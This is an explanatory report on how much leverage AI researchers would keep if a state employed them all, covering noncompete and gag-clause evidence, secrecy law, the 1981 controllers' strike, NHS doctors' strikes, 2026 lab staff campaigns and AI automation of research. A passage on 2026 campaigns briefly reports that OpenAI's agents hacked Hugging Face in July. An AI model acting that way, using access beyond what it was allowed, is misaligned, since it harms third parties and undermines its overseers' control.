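In July 2015, Hawaii banned noncompetes for technology workers only. *Locked In?* (Balasubramanian, Chang and colleagues, 2022) compared these workers with people in other Hawaiian industries and with technology workers in other states. The ban raised new hires' monthly pay by 4.2 percent and average pay for all technology workers by 0.7 percent. The larger effect on new hires makes sense because the law covered only new contracts. Technology workers also left their jobs about 11 percent more often.

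The same law also banned clauses that stop people from recruiting their former co-workers, according to National Law Review's *Hawaii Bans Non-Compete and Non-Solicit Clauses*, so the noncompete ban may not explain the whole effect. Clauses against recruiting could matter a lot to AI researchers. In November 2023, the threat by OpenAI's staff to quit was strong because they could all go to Microsoft together.

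Hawaii is a small market, so Balasubramanian and colleagues also followed workers in 30 states between 1991 and 2008. After eight years, technology workers who started in a state with average enforcement had earned 4.6 percent less in total than similar workers who started in a state that did not enforce noncompetes. This comparison is weaker than the Hawaiian one because states differ in many other ways.

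Oregon's ban on noncompete agreements, which took effect in 2008, covered hourly workers and people earning less than the median income for a family of four, according to *How Noncompete Agreements Stifle Workers* from the University of Maryland's Robert H. Smith School of Business. *Low-Wage Workers and the Enforceability of Non-Compete Agreements* (Lipsitz and Starr, 2020) found that more of these workers moved directly from one job to another after the ban, while their hours did not change.

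After the ban, hourly wages rose by 2 to 3 percent on average, even though most hourly workers had never signed a noncompete. If the whole gain went to workers who had signed one, their wages rose by 14 to 21 percent. Lipsitz and Starr think the true gain for signers is probably lower, because the ban also helped workers who had not signed.

The broadest evidence comes from *The Labor Market Effects of Legal Restrictions on Worker Mobility* (Johnson, Lavetti and Lipsitz, 2023), which covers every change in state noncompete law from 1991 to 2014. Court rulings accounted for about 90 percent of the changes, which makes the results more credible because judges have to follow precedent and are less likely than legislators to respond to the local economy. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of enforceability reduced average earnings by about 2 percent. A nationwide end to enforcement might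 raise earnings by 3.5 to 13.7 percent, but that estimate goes well beyond the changes in the paper's data.

Stricter enforcement of noncompetes hurt most in occupations whose workers rarely switch to another occupation, which suggests it could be especially harmful to specialists in training frontier models. It also stopped workers from benefiting from later hiring booms. Their pay reflected the job market when they were hired, rather than the best job market since then, as it did where noncompetes were hard to enforce.

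Noncompetes can also reduce the pay of people who never signed one. Johnson and colleagues found that when one state made noncompetes easier to enforce, earnings fell among workers just across the border. *Mobility Constraint Externalities* links widespread, enforceable noncompetes to fewer job offers and lower wages for everyone in an industry. If a large lab used them, recruiters might approach fewer researchers, even at other labs, because finding out who was free to move would take time.

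The evidence on highly paid workers is less clear. Among the studies that Johnson and colleagues review, one found that doctors earned more in states with stricter enforcement, and two studies of executives reached opposite conclusions. An employer may train people more, or trust them with more, if it expects them to stay. People with good lawyers may also negotiate higher pay in return for signing a noncompete. AI researchers could do the same while several labs wanted to hire them, but would find it much harder if the state were the only employer.

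### Clauses that work without a court

*Noncompete Agreements in the U.S. Labor Force* (Starr, Prescott and Bishara, 2020) reports a survey in which about 18 percent of American workers had a noncompete. Only 10 percent of employees had negotiated over the clause. About a third first saw it after accepting the job, when many had presumably turned down their other offers.

Many employers use noncompetes in states that do not enforce them, and the clauses seem to work there anyway. In *The Behavioral Effects of (Unenforceable) Contracts* (2020), Starr, Prescott and Bishara used data on 11,500 workers to compare people with and without noncompetes. Those with noncompetes changed jobs less often and were more likely to choose an employer that did not compete with their old one, whether or not their state enforced the clause. Both groups searched for jobs and received offers at similar rates,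 but they differed when deciding whether to accept an offer. Many workers with noncompetes said the clause was an important reason for turning a competitor down, and those who thought a lawsuit was likely were more likely to give that reason.

A review in the online law journal Jotwell reports that about 70 percent of employees in states that do not enforce noncompetes wrongly believed the clauses were enforceable. Prescott and Starr conclude in *Subjective Beliefs about Contract Enforceability* that this mistake probably leads people to pass up better jobs.

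AI researchers can afford lawyers and probably make this mistake less often, but even a small chance of a lawsuit can matter. If losing in court would leave the researcher with the job worth 2, the rival's offer of 7 stops raising her pay once she puts her chance of losing above 40 percent. She might worry more about a government that could prosecute her than about a lab that could only sue.

### The law in the United States and Britain

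California has refused to enforce nearly all employee noncompetes since 1872. Since January 2024 the state's law has covered agreements that workers signed in other states, and workers can sue employers who try to enforce them. Florida, by contrast, let employers bind some highly paid workers to noncompetes for up to four years in a 2025 law.

In April 2024 the Federal Trade Commission issued a rule that would have banned almost all noncompetes nationwide. A federal judge in Texas struck it down that August, before it took effect, ruling that the commission had no authority to make it. The commission dropped its appeal in September 2025, so a researcher's freedom to change labs still depends largely on where she works.

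British courts enforce noncompetes if they protect a legitimate business interest and go no further than reasonably necessary. In November 2025 the government began consulting on whether to limit or ban them.

Google DeepMind has used noncompete clauses to keep some staff, especially those working on Google's Gemini models, from joining rivals for several months, according to former employees quoted in TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules*. Some senior researchers had to spend a full year on *garden leave*, in which the employer keeps paying someone who may not work for anyone else. One former employee asked, "Who wants to sign you for starting in a year?" A researcher doing the same job in California could start at a rival the following week.

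### OpenAI's ban on criticism

A *non-disparagement clause* bars a person from criticizing her employer. It hardly affects the value of a rival's offer, but it weakens what Hirschman called voice. A researcher who leaves over a surveillance contract can still join another lab, but she cannot tell the public or her former colleagues why she left.

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. The agreement also barred them from mentioning that it existed. People who refused could lose their vested equity. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance at OpenAI, refused to sign, and said the equity he was giving up was about 85 percent of his family's wealth.

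Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he was embarrassed by the provision and had not known about it. Piper then published company documents that contained the provision and bore his signature. Some former employees had also learned that OpenAI could exclude them from share sales. Because OpenAI was private, exclusion could have left them with valuable shares they could not sell.

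Within a week of the first report, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity. It also released them from the ban on criticizing the company, unless the ban was mutual. Kokotajlo kept his equity. In June he and 12 other current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking AI companies to give up such clauses and let employees warn the public about risks.

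OpenAI changed its policy quickly after the terms became public, probably because it was competing for staff and depended on its reputation among them. A state monopoly would have less reason to worry about recruits going elsewhere. It could also classify the agreement, which might make a leak like the one to Vox a crime.

### Google DeepMind's version

Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at Google DeepMind in London, told the BBC on October 21, 2026, that she had resigned over Google's work with the US and Israeli militaries. Her own project aimed to reduce energy waste in the electricity grid. She told Breese (2026), in an interview for *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, that this work was "building the nice face of the devil". Biddle (2026) stresses in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that she objected to current military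 contracts, not speculative disasters. Moving her to another team would not have satisfied her, since she already had nothing to do with the contracts.

Liguori broke a clause in her contract that barred her from criticizing Google for life when she spoke publicly. On the same day Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist who had also resigned over military work, published a similar clause from an agreement he had signed in 2024. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* reports that current staff then checked their contracts, and dozens joined a discussion on an internal messaging platform. On October 30 an executive told them that Google would not enforce the clause against people who left. By November 3 the company had also stopped asking new employees to keep quiet after leaving, but had not changed existing contracts.

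British law already voids a contract term to the extent that it would stop a worker from making a protected disclosure. To qualify, the worker must reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show, for example, a crime, a breach of a legal duty or a danger to health and safety. A researcher who thinks a lawful military contract is immoral might not qualify. One employee doubted that Google could enforce the clause and said that, if it couldn't, the purpose was "to basically intimidate people", according to NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks*.

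### Secrecy agreements with the state

A state that had absorbed every domestic lab would hardly need noncompetes at home, because researchers would have no competitor there to join. It would worry more about what researchers might tell foreign labs, publish, or use in their own companies.

Americans who get a security clearance sign a secrecy agreement that binds them for life unless the government releases them. It also requires them to give the government anything they earn by breaking it. Someone who discloses national defense information can face up to ten years in prison under the Espionage Act. Private researchers already risk prison too, because stealing a company's trade secrets is a federal crime with a maximum sentence of ten years, or 15 if the thief means to benefit a foreign government.

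The government has more power than a company to decide what counts as secret. A company that sues over a trade secret has to prove that the information was valuable and that it took reasonable steps to protect it, and it loses the trade secret if the information becomes public. Officials can classify information themselves, and courts rarely question their judgment. The duty of secrecy also continues after a leak, so a former employee may have to refuse to confirm something her new colleagues have read in a newspaper.

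Intelligence agencies also require *prepublication review*, in which former staff submit what they write about their work before anyone else sees it. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer who had served in Saigon, skipped this review when he published a book in 1977 about the agency's conduct as South Vietnam fell. The government did not claim that the book contained classified information, but in *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court ruled six to three, without hearing oral argument, that he had broken his agreement and had to give the government all his profits from the book.

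If a state AI project used the same rule, a former researcher might need permission to publish a paper, give a lecture or criticize the project in a newspaper. If she skipped the review, she could lose her earnings from the work even if it revealed nothing secret. Reviews can take months, so a vote on the program she wanted to criticize might be over before she got permission. Five former officials challenged the existing review system as too vague and slow, but a federal appeals court upheld it in 2021.

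### Information that is born secret

The Atomic Energy Act defines a category called *restricted data*, which covers the design and manufacture of nuclear weapons, the production of fissile material and the use of that material to produce energy. Most government information becomes classified only when an official decides to classify it, but restricted data is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, unless officials have declassified it. The government claims that this applies even to the ideas of a private citizen who has never seen a classified document. Someone who discloses restricted data to harm the United States can go to prison for life.

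Courts have hardly tested that claim. In March 1979 a federal judge temporarily stopped *The Progressive* magazine from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer, Howard Morland, had no clearance and had worked from public sources and interviews. The government dropped the case six months later, after other publications had printed similar information, so no higher court ruled on whether the law was constitutional.

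No such category exists for AI. If Congress created one for frontier training methods, a researcher who resigned and had an idea at home the following year could not tell anyone about it or build a company on it. In the running example, the rule might eliminate all 5 units for her frontier knowledge and leave only the 2 for general skill. It could even reduce the value of teaching if she had to avoid every subject close to her old work.

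Congress would also find it much harder to define the category for AI. Few people outside weapons programs need to know how to compress plutonium, but a method for training a frontier model may also work for a small model that predicts the weather.

### Secret inventions

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the US Patent Office can order an inventor to keep her invention secret if a defense agency says that publishing it would harm national security. An order lasts up to a year, but the government can renew it indefinitely. While the order lasts, the inventor gets no patent and can go to prison if she publishes, though she may ask for compensation. About 6,000 orders have been in force in recent years, some of them covering inventions that the government did not fund.

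In 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, received a secrecy order covering an encryption device he had designed. His university protested publicly, and the government withdrew the order within a few months. A researcher at a state laboratory would probably not have an employer willing to take their side.

The Act applies only to patent applications, so a researcher could avoid it by not filing one. Its history is still evidence of how secrecy affects a field. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2023) studies more than 11,000 patent applications that the United States kept secret during the Second World War. The secrecy orders seem to have kept sensitive technology out of public view. But companies that received them moved their patenting into other fields, and this shift lasted until at least 1960. Other inventors also built less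 on the secret inventions, and fewer of those inventions reached the market.

Gross studied inventions, not inventors' pay. But if companies avoided fields where they could not profit from their discoveries, good students might avoid a state AI program for the same reason.

### Achievements that nobody can see

Clifford Cocks, a young mathematician at the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, worked out a practical method of public-key encryption in 1973. It lets people exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a key. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman discovered much the same method in the United States four years later. They published it, became famous and founded a company to sell it. GCHQ kept Cocks's work secret until 1997.

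An employer that had wanted to hire Cocks in 1980 could not have known what he was worth. Suppose a rival that could see both records would offer 7 to the researcher in the running example and 3 to a less accomplished colleague. If it cannot tell them apart and thinks each is equally likely to apply, it will offer 5, which is no more than the researcher can get by bargaining without a rival.

The rival may offer even less once it considers what her current employer knows. Her lab can tell the two researchers apart, so it will give her a raise if it has to and let her colleague leave. A rival that expects this will assume that anyone it can hire is probably the weaker researcher, so it will offer closer to 3. *Layoffs and Lemons* (Robert Gibbons and Lawrence Katz, 1991) found evidence of similar reasoning. White-collar workers whom employers had chosen to lay off earned less in their next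 jobs than similar workers whose plant had closed.

Secrecy can reduce a researcher's pay even if she never wants to reveal anything and no rival employer asks her to. Job applicants can normally point to papers and products, but the CIA and the National Security Agency want to review even a former employee's résumé. Former colleagues can vouch for her in general terms, though they may have to leave out the discovery that made her valuable.

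### The security case and narrower rules

A researcher who knows which of 50 training methods succeeded could tell a foreign lab in a few sentences, saving it months of work on the other 49. A court could not undo that disclosure, or the disclosure of a weakness in a model's safeguards. The threat of prison may deter her from telling, but a lawsuit afterward would do little good. A government that paid for the research would have a strong reason to insist on secrecy.

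Noncompetes are a poor way to protect secrets. They keep a researcher out of a domestic lab that may protect secrets just as well, and they do nothing to stop an employee who spies while still in the job. Klaus Fuchs passed the design of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union while he was working at Los Alamos. *A State Policymakers Guide to Non compete Reform* (Economic Innovation Group, 2021) argues that nondisclosure agreements and trade secret law can protect employers without keeping workers out of other jobs. These protections leave workers free to move only if the secrecy duties they impose are narrow.

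The state could narrow a lifelong secrecy duty by listing what is secret, such as model weights, source code, specific training methods and known weaknesses in safeguards, and leaving the researcher free to use everything else. Officials could reasonably object that a detailed list would tell spies what to look for. They could keep the list classified and show it to the researcher when she left, so that she at least knew what she could discuss with another employer.

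The secrecy duty could also expire after a fixed term. If frontier knowledge lost half its value every year, only an eighth would be left after three years, and a lifelong duty would protect very little after that. A fixed term would suit most training methods, but officials would need the power to extend it for weapon-making instructions, which can stay dangerous for decades.

Federal trade secret law offers a model for protecting secrets while leaving people free to change jobs. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a judge can restrict someone's new job only with evidence that the person threatens to misuse a secret, not merely because they know it. The Act also protects people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer to report a suspected crime. A state project could let its researchers take concerns to cleared legislators on similar terms, even when those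 concerns are about lawful uses of its AI.

Prepublication review could have a deadline, after which the researcher could publish unless officials went to court. Her employer could give her an unclassified statement of her achievements to show to universities and companies that had no right to see the details. A ban on criticism that revealed no secrets would be hard to justify on security grounds.

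Letting her use secret methods at any lab cleared to know them would do the most to raise her pay. Contractors could then bid for her knowledge without any secrets leaving the program. This would not help her if the state ran only one lab, because she would have nowhere else to use the methods.

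## What researchers could still withhold or secure in advance

If a state employed every frontier researcher, it would be the only buyer of their work and would have no one else to hire. If the researchers bargained as a group, the result would be a *bilateral monopoly*, a market with one buyer and one seller. The usual example is a town with one mine and one miners' union. Neither side can go elsewhere, so both lose if they fail to agree.

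In the earlier example of a single employer, 500 researchers each add 10 to output and earn 5. The employer loses 5 of the 2,500 it keeps if one of them quits, but all 2,500 if they all stop work. A union could therefore hold out for more than 5 each, up to 10, because above that the employer would be better off without them.

A union could also create jobs. Suppose it wins a minimum rate of 8. Without that minimum, the employer stops at 500 researchers because hiring another would mean raising everyone else's pay. With it, everyone already earns 8, so a recruit costs 8 and adds 10 in value, and the employer hires all 800 people who will work at that rate.

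Where pay settles depends on how well each side can survive a dispute. If *b* is what a researcher lives on while she is on strike, and *d* is what the employer still gets from her post while she is away, the Nash formula becomes

pay = b + β(y − b − d).

If β is 0.5, output is 10 and neither side has any income during a dispute, the researcher gets 5. A strike fund that paid her 2 during the dispute would raise that to 6. Without the fund, if the employer could still produce 6 of the 10 units without her, she would get 2, the same as the job outside frontier AI pays.

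### What they could withhold

Researchers with no other job in their field can still refuse to join, work less hard, keep what they know to themselves, or strike.

Scientists tried withholding their labor from Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, a program to shoot down nuclear missiles. By 1986 about 6,500 academic scientists and engineers had pledged to take no money from it, including more than half the faculty of the 20 leading American physics departments. The program still found plenty of other applicants, and the spending continued. A boycott would do more damage to a state AI project if it included most of the people who could train a frontier model, but many of them would be giving up the work they most wanted to do.

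Employers have a harder time dealing with people who stay but stop trying. jhallard imagines a lab that the government has forced to retrain a model. Staff stop working late, write cautious memos to protect themselves, and take twice as long as usual to deliver the new model. Alexandre Mas found something similar among police officers in New Jersey, who could not legally strike. In *Pay, Reference Points, and Police Performance* (2006), he compared towns where an arbitrator had chosen the officers' pay proposal with towns where the arbitrator had chosen the employer's. Where the officers lost, arrest rates fell and reported crime rose.

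Research is hard to supervise, so a researcher who objects to a surveillance program could probably get away with slowing down her work. But a slowdown is a clumsy form of protest, because it also delays work she may care about, such as testing the model's safeguards, and officials may not realize she is protesting.

Her tacit knowledge, what she knows how to do but has never written down, protects her more because, as jhallard points out, the state cannot seize it. Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi made a similar argument about nuclear weapons in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), after interviewing designers who had needed years to develop their judgment. A state could reduce this advantage by making researchers document their experiments and train understudies. It would have to do so before a dispute, because a researcher about to resign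 would have little reason to write a good manual.

### The controllers' strike of 1981

In 1981 nearly all civilian air traffic controllers in the United States worked for one employer, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Their union, the Professional Air Traffic Controllers Organization (PATCO), had endorsed Ronald Reagan for president in October 1980, after he promised them modern equipment and better staffing (Joseph McCartin, *Collision Course*, 2011).

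The controllers wanted a raise of $10,000 each, a 32-hour week and earlier retirement. By estimates at the time, these demands would have cost about $770 million and the government's offer about $40 million. PATCO's leaders accepted a deal in June, but about 95 percent of the members who voted rejected it.

Federal law made it a crime for government employees to strike, and controllers had signed a promise not to. On August 3 nearly 13,000 of them walked out anyway. Reagan gave them 48 hours to come back. About 1,300 did, and on August 5 he dismissed the other 11,345 and barred them from federal employment for life. Judges fined the union heavily and jailed some local leaders. In October a federal labor board took away PATCO's right to represent controllers.

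The FAA had planned for a strike. It put about 3,000 supervisors and several hundred military controllers to work alongside the controllers who had stayed, and it limited flights at the busiest airports. Airlines were soon flying roughly three quarters of their normal schedules. Tens of thousands of people applied for the strikers' jobs.

Rebuilding the workforce took far longer, about a decade. New controllers needed years of training, and many failed. In 1986 government auditors found that the FAA still had too few fully qualified controllers and recommended restricting air traffic until it had enough. Airlines said they were losing about $30 million a day early in the strike. At that rate, a month's losses would have exceeded the estimated cost of all the union's demands.

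Reagan let the dismissed controllers apply for other federal jobs that December, but the FAA could not rehire them until President Clinton lifted the ban in 1993. By 2006 the agency had rehired only about 850.

The government badly needed the controllers, and they seem to have thought this would force it to settle. But it could manage without them for a while, and it had a reason to spend more on defeating them than their demands would have cost. A generous deal might have encouraged more illegal strikes among the millions of other federal workers. A private lab facing one angry team has less reason to worry about precedent.

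A strike can succeed even if it is illegal. In March 1970 about 200,000 postal workers walked out. Richard Nixon sent troops to sort mail in New York, but the troops did it badly, and the government could not replace so many people. The strikers went back to work after eight days. They got raises and the right to bargain over pay, and the government dismissed none of them for striking.

### British doctors

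Resident doctors are qualified doctors who are still training to become specialists or family doctors. In England nearly all of them work for the National Health Service (NHS), so they also face one dominant public employer, but they can strike legally.

In June 2026, resident doctors voted to accept a settlement after 21 days of strikes in less than a year. The settlement left their average pay 35.2 percent higher than four years earlier, before adjusting for inflation, and promised up to 4,500 more training places, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Resident doctors agree deal with Government to end strikes* (2026). Most of that increase came before the deal. The department's *Resident doctors to vote on government offer to end strikes* (2026) puts this year's raise at 4.9 percent.

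The department says that each strike day cost the NHS about £50 million, or about £1 billion over the 21 days, and that hospitals delivered 94.1 percent of planned care during the last round. Both claims come from the employer. If they are right, the NHS could keep most of its planned work going, but at a high cost.

The doctors' outside option is harder to judge, because a doctor who leaves because she cannot find a post has no leverage over the NHS. *One in five doctors not working in UK after foundation training* (Pickover and Dean, 2026) reports that 21 percent of those who finished their first two years of postgraduate training in 2024 were not working as doctors in the UK a year later, up from 11 percent in 2020. Some had gone abroad and others had left medicine. The General Medical Council, which regulates doctors, thinks the British job market has become tougher for them.

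Direct evidence of emigration is more modest. *Thousands of doctors could be considering leaving UK practice*, from the GMC, reports that about 4,000 doctors who gave up their licenses or left the register in 2023 listed working abroad among their reasons. The GMC's chief executive called that number comparably low. *Workplace experiences prove too much to bear*, from the British Medical Association, the doctors' union, reports a later survey in which 12 percent said they were likely to move abroad to practice. In a survey of doctors who had moved abroad since 2018, a fifth had gone to Australia, according to Personnel Today.

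The NHS also recruits abroad. About 42 percent of licensed doctors in the UK qualified in other countries (GMC, *workforce report*). Recruiting abroad gives the NHS a large pool of replacements, but it also means that many of its staff have already moved country once and could do so again. In 2024, 4,880 doctors who had qualified abroad left UK practice, 26 percent more than the year before (GMC, *UK health services risk ‘huge holes’ if internationally qualified doctors quit*, 2025).

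In March 2026 the government gave up part of this pool with a law that gives UK graduates priority for specialist training. The law helped residents get jobs and made them harder to replace. The group that includes most overseas-trained doctors took 28 percent of places in 2025 and 1.8 percent in 2026, according to LBC's *Prioritising UK graduates for NHS training boosts number of homegrown doctors* (2026).

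### Why the doctors did better

The biggest difference was probably the law. A British employer cannot lawfully dismiss staff for taking part in a legal strike, so the doctors could stop work for a few days, lose a few days' pay, and return to the same jobs. They could then strike again, whereas the controllers had to win at the first attempt.

The ability to move abroad also helped the doctors, though probably less. The government had reason to worry that doctors would leave after the dispute, whereas few American controllers could have continued their careers in another country. But British doctors could emigrate throughout the years when their pay was losing value, and the government made its largest concessions only after they started striking.

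The doctors' gains are not secure either. In October senior hospital doctors called a two-day strike for late November after the government proposed a 2.4 percent raise for the following year, when inflation was 3.5 percent (Cyprus Mail, *Senior doctors in England set to strike over pay offer in November*, 2026).

Researchers at a US state laboratory would be in much the same legal position as the controllers. The president can also exclude agencies that do national security work from collective bargaining, as Trump did with a large part of the government in March 2025. Researchers employed by a contractor could usually strike, but if a strike endangers national health or safety, the president can ask a court to delay it for up to 80 days. Truman first used that power in March 1948, in a dispute at the atomic laboratory in Oak Ridge, Tennessee.

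A research strike would also put less immediate pressure on the government than a strike that grounds flights. Stranded passengers complain within hours, but the public would not notice if a training run started a month late. Officials would notice if they were racing a foreign program, so researchers' leverage would depend heavily on whether the government thought it was in a race.

### The staff campaigns of 2026

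AI researchers have relied on petitions, public criticism and resignations rather than strikes. The July statement known as "Pacing the Frontier" asked the US government to support tools for slowing frontier AI. Of its more than 1,000 signatories, 394 worked at OpenAI, according to Korbak, Wang and Balesni in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*.

In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and publicly attacked its safety practices. Several colleagues still at the company endorsed his concerns (Curi 2026, *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*). Coxon later pledged to donate his equity (Zvi, *AI #195*).

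The companies did change some policies. On September 12 Sam Altman promised to give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. OpenAI backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, an auditing bill in California. Its president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticized. Google DeepMind stopped enforcing its lifetime ban on criticism by former employees because staff complained.

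Staff can claim most of the credit for the change at Google, which came within days of their complaints and addressed exactly what they had complained about. They probably influenced Brockman too, though dropping the plan also saved him $25 million. Their effect on the bills and on outside evaluation is much less clear. An OpenAI spokesperson told Curi that the company's policy positions ultimately depend on what it sees in its own technology. Other sources said executives were reacting to safety incidents and a political backlash. In July, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, which would have pushed OpenAI toward outside evaluation even if nobody had signed anything.

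None of these campaigns included a threat to resign together like the one OpenAI's staff made in November 2023, but executives knew the researchers could leave. Curi attributes the researchers' influence to their scarcity, and an OpenAI investor told her that AI companies' chief executives have to take safety seriously to keep top researchers. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, also thinks companies listen because they fear losing staff and putting off recruits, though he adds that many people inside them want to do the right thing. He is arguing for more such pressure, so he has a reason to stress its successes.

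At the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Security staff had asked them to unlock their personal phones, according to a Wall Street Journal account carried in Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. OpenAI said it fired them for breaking rules on sensitive information, not for speaking out. The three said they had followed the practices of the time and had never received a written explanation. In their open letter, they warned that former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

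All three had worked in AI safety elsewhere before joining OpenAI, and other labs and nonprofits hire people with their skills. If the state were the only frontier AI employer, the same dismissals could have ended their careers in frontier AI, and their colleagues would have had far more reason to keep quiet.

Even when they could leave for rival employers, staff have struggled to make concessions last. In 2018 Google decided not to renew a Pentagon contract for analyzing drone footage after thousands of employees protested, and it promised not to build AI for weapons. The Pentagon found other suppliers, and in February 2025 Google dropped the promise.

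### AI systems as replacements

The FAA replaced striking controllers with supervisors and soldiers, and a state AI project might replace researchers with AI systems. jhallard calls researchers' leverage a "depreciating asset" because every frontier lab is trying to automate its own research. A lab that depends on 200 irreplaceable people is hard to coerce. If it depended instead on 15 executives supervising automated research, the government could treat it like any other defense contractor, since it can replace or pressure individual executives. The state might therefore do best to wait until it no longer needed the researchers, which jhallard calls "nationalization by patience".

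The labs have published their own measures of this trend. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic says its model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company adopted in May. In September it said Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February. People still supervise that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI says it has built an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined tasks a skilled researcher would need a few days to finish. But OpenAI also reports that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed a person to step in.

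*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes an outside test in which Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. The test covered only two cases, and newer models have come out since.

None of these figures measures how much research a lab would get done if its staff stopped work for a month, which is what would matter in a dispute. A lab could write four fifths of its code with Claude and still be helpless without the people who decide what to build. jhallard also thinks the last 50 people might keep enormous leverage indefinitely, although nobody knows whether there will be such a group.

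Automation can raise a researcher's pay for a time. Suppose AI tools double what she adds, from 10 to 20, while AI systems could produce 6 without her. With β at 0.5 and no strike fund, she would get 0.5 × (20 − 6) = 7, compared with 5 before she had the tools. If the systems improved until they could produce 16 without her, she would get 2. Her leverage depends on how much more the lab produces with her than without her. A lab that had to switch off its agents after an incident like the Hugging Face hack would need its researchers again.

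### Before and after joining

A researcher has the most bargaining power before she joins a state project, especially if private labs still exist, because the state then has to offer her something better than they do. Once she has moved her family, signed a lifelong secrecy agreement and let her contacts lapse, it no longer has to. Economists call this the *hold-up problem*, in which one side commits to something that is worth much less outside the relationship and the other side then demands better terms.

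Suppose the state offers a researcher $800,000 a year for five years, while a private lab offers $700,000. She accepts the state's offer, the private labs close, and after a year the state cuts her pay to $500,000. Over five years she earns $2.8 million instead of the $3.5 million she would have earned at the private lab. If she had seen this coming, she would have asked for a signing bonus of at least $700,000.

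Paying a researcher in advance can protect her if the state breaks a promise about pay, but it doesn't protect her if the state breaks a promise about how it will use her work. If the state promises never to use her model for domestic surveillance and later does so, she cannot take the model back. The state could place a deposit with a third party, to be paid to her if it broke the promise. That would make breaking it more expensive, but the state might consider the ability to run a surveillance system worth the money.

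Researchers could get better terms by negotiating together before a takeover, while they could still work for other employers. A state that expected this would probably try to sign up the most important people first.

### Which protections would last

Most protections that researchers could ask for would help with some demands and not with others.

| Protection | What it would help her do | How the state could weaken it |
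|---|---|---|
| Several employers within the program | Escape a bad manager or a pay cut | Set one pay scale, or give every contractor the same project |
| A clearance that carries over | Change contractors quickly | Open a case against her |
| Independent appeals | Challenge a dismissal or a lost clearance | Withhold the evidence as secret |
| A right to return to outside work | Leave without losing her income | Take over the outside employer, or widen her secrecy duties |
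| A collective agreement | Bargain and object alongside colleagues | Exclude the program from bargaining law |
| A protected reporting channel | Report danger or illegality without losing her job | Receive the report and ignore it |

The right to return would strengthen her threat to resign the most, because it directly improves her outside option. Soldiers already have this right under American law, which generally requires their civilian employers to take them back after up to five years of service. University scientists can also work for federal agencies for a few years and then return to their posts. In the running example, a guaranteed university post would raise her outside option from 2 to 4. Her threat to leave over surveillance would then be credible if that use bothered her by more than 3.5, rather than 5.5. Her pay might not change, since she could already get 5 by bargaining.

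A collective agreement is less certain to help. British agreements did not protect highly skilled workers' pay in concentrated markets, and a union would struggle to bargain over work that its officers were not cleared to discuss. It could still keep the employer from singling out members one at a time, as happened to Joseph Rotblat, who left Los Alamos without telling his colleagues why.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes stronger reporting channels for a US government project. It distinguishes channels that only inform leaders of a disagreement from those that have to resolve it. At the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a three-person panel, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command, reviews technical objections, and the employee can appeal. In the version for the AI project, someone else could present the employee's case so that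 the employee stayed anonymous.

A channel for registering dissent may achieve very little. In January 2017, about 1,000 American diplomats signed a dissent memo against Trump's travel ban. The White House press secretary replied that they could get with the program or go.

Legal protection for people who use dissent channels is also patchy. Hastings-Woodhouse reports that the federal office that handles whistleblower complaints considers it "untested" whether existing law covers them. A separate law protects many employees of contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but it may be impossible to show that a danger from an unfinished model is specific. She suggests protecting anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely.

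She would also let any technical employee who feared an extreme and imminent danger stop a training run immediately. One designated colleague would carry out the instruction. Increasingly senior people would have to approve keeping the run stopped, and a board would make the final decision. Toyota similarly lets anyone on a production line stop it. A researcher could use this power without having another job offer. A saboteur could abuse it, though not for long if senior staff had to approve any stop beyond the first hour. This power would not help the researcher who objected to a surveillance contract, because a model can be safe to train and still do something that researcher finds abhorrent.

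### Enforcing a secret contract

A researcher might ask the state to put its promises in a contract, but if the contract is secret, American courts may refuse to hear a suit to enforce it.

William Lloyd's estate claimed that Abraham Lincoln had hired him in 1861 to spy on the Confederacy for $200 a month, and that the government had paid only his expenses. In *Totten v. United States* (1876), the Supreme Court threw out the claim. It held that nobody could sue over a contract for secret services, because the suit would expose the secret.

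The Court applied the rule again in *Tenet v. Doe* (2005). A married couple said the CIA had persuaded them to spy during the Cold War by promising to support them for life. The agency resettled them in the United States and paid them a stipend, which it stopped once the husband earned enough. When he lost his job, the agency refused to resume the payments. The Court ruled unanimously that the couple could not sue, even on constitutional grounds.

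These rulings concern people whose relationship with the government was secret. In *Tenet*, the Court distinguished the couple from an acknowledged CIA employee, like the one it had allowed to sue in *Webster v. Doe*. So a researcher who openly worked for a known state laboratory could probably sue over an ordinary pay dispute. If she worked for a contractor, she could sue the contractor.

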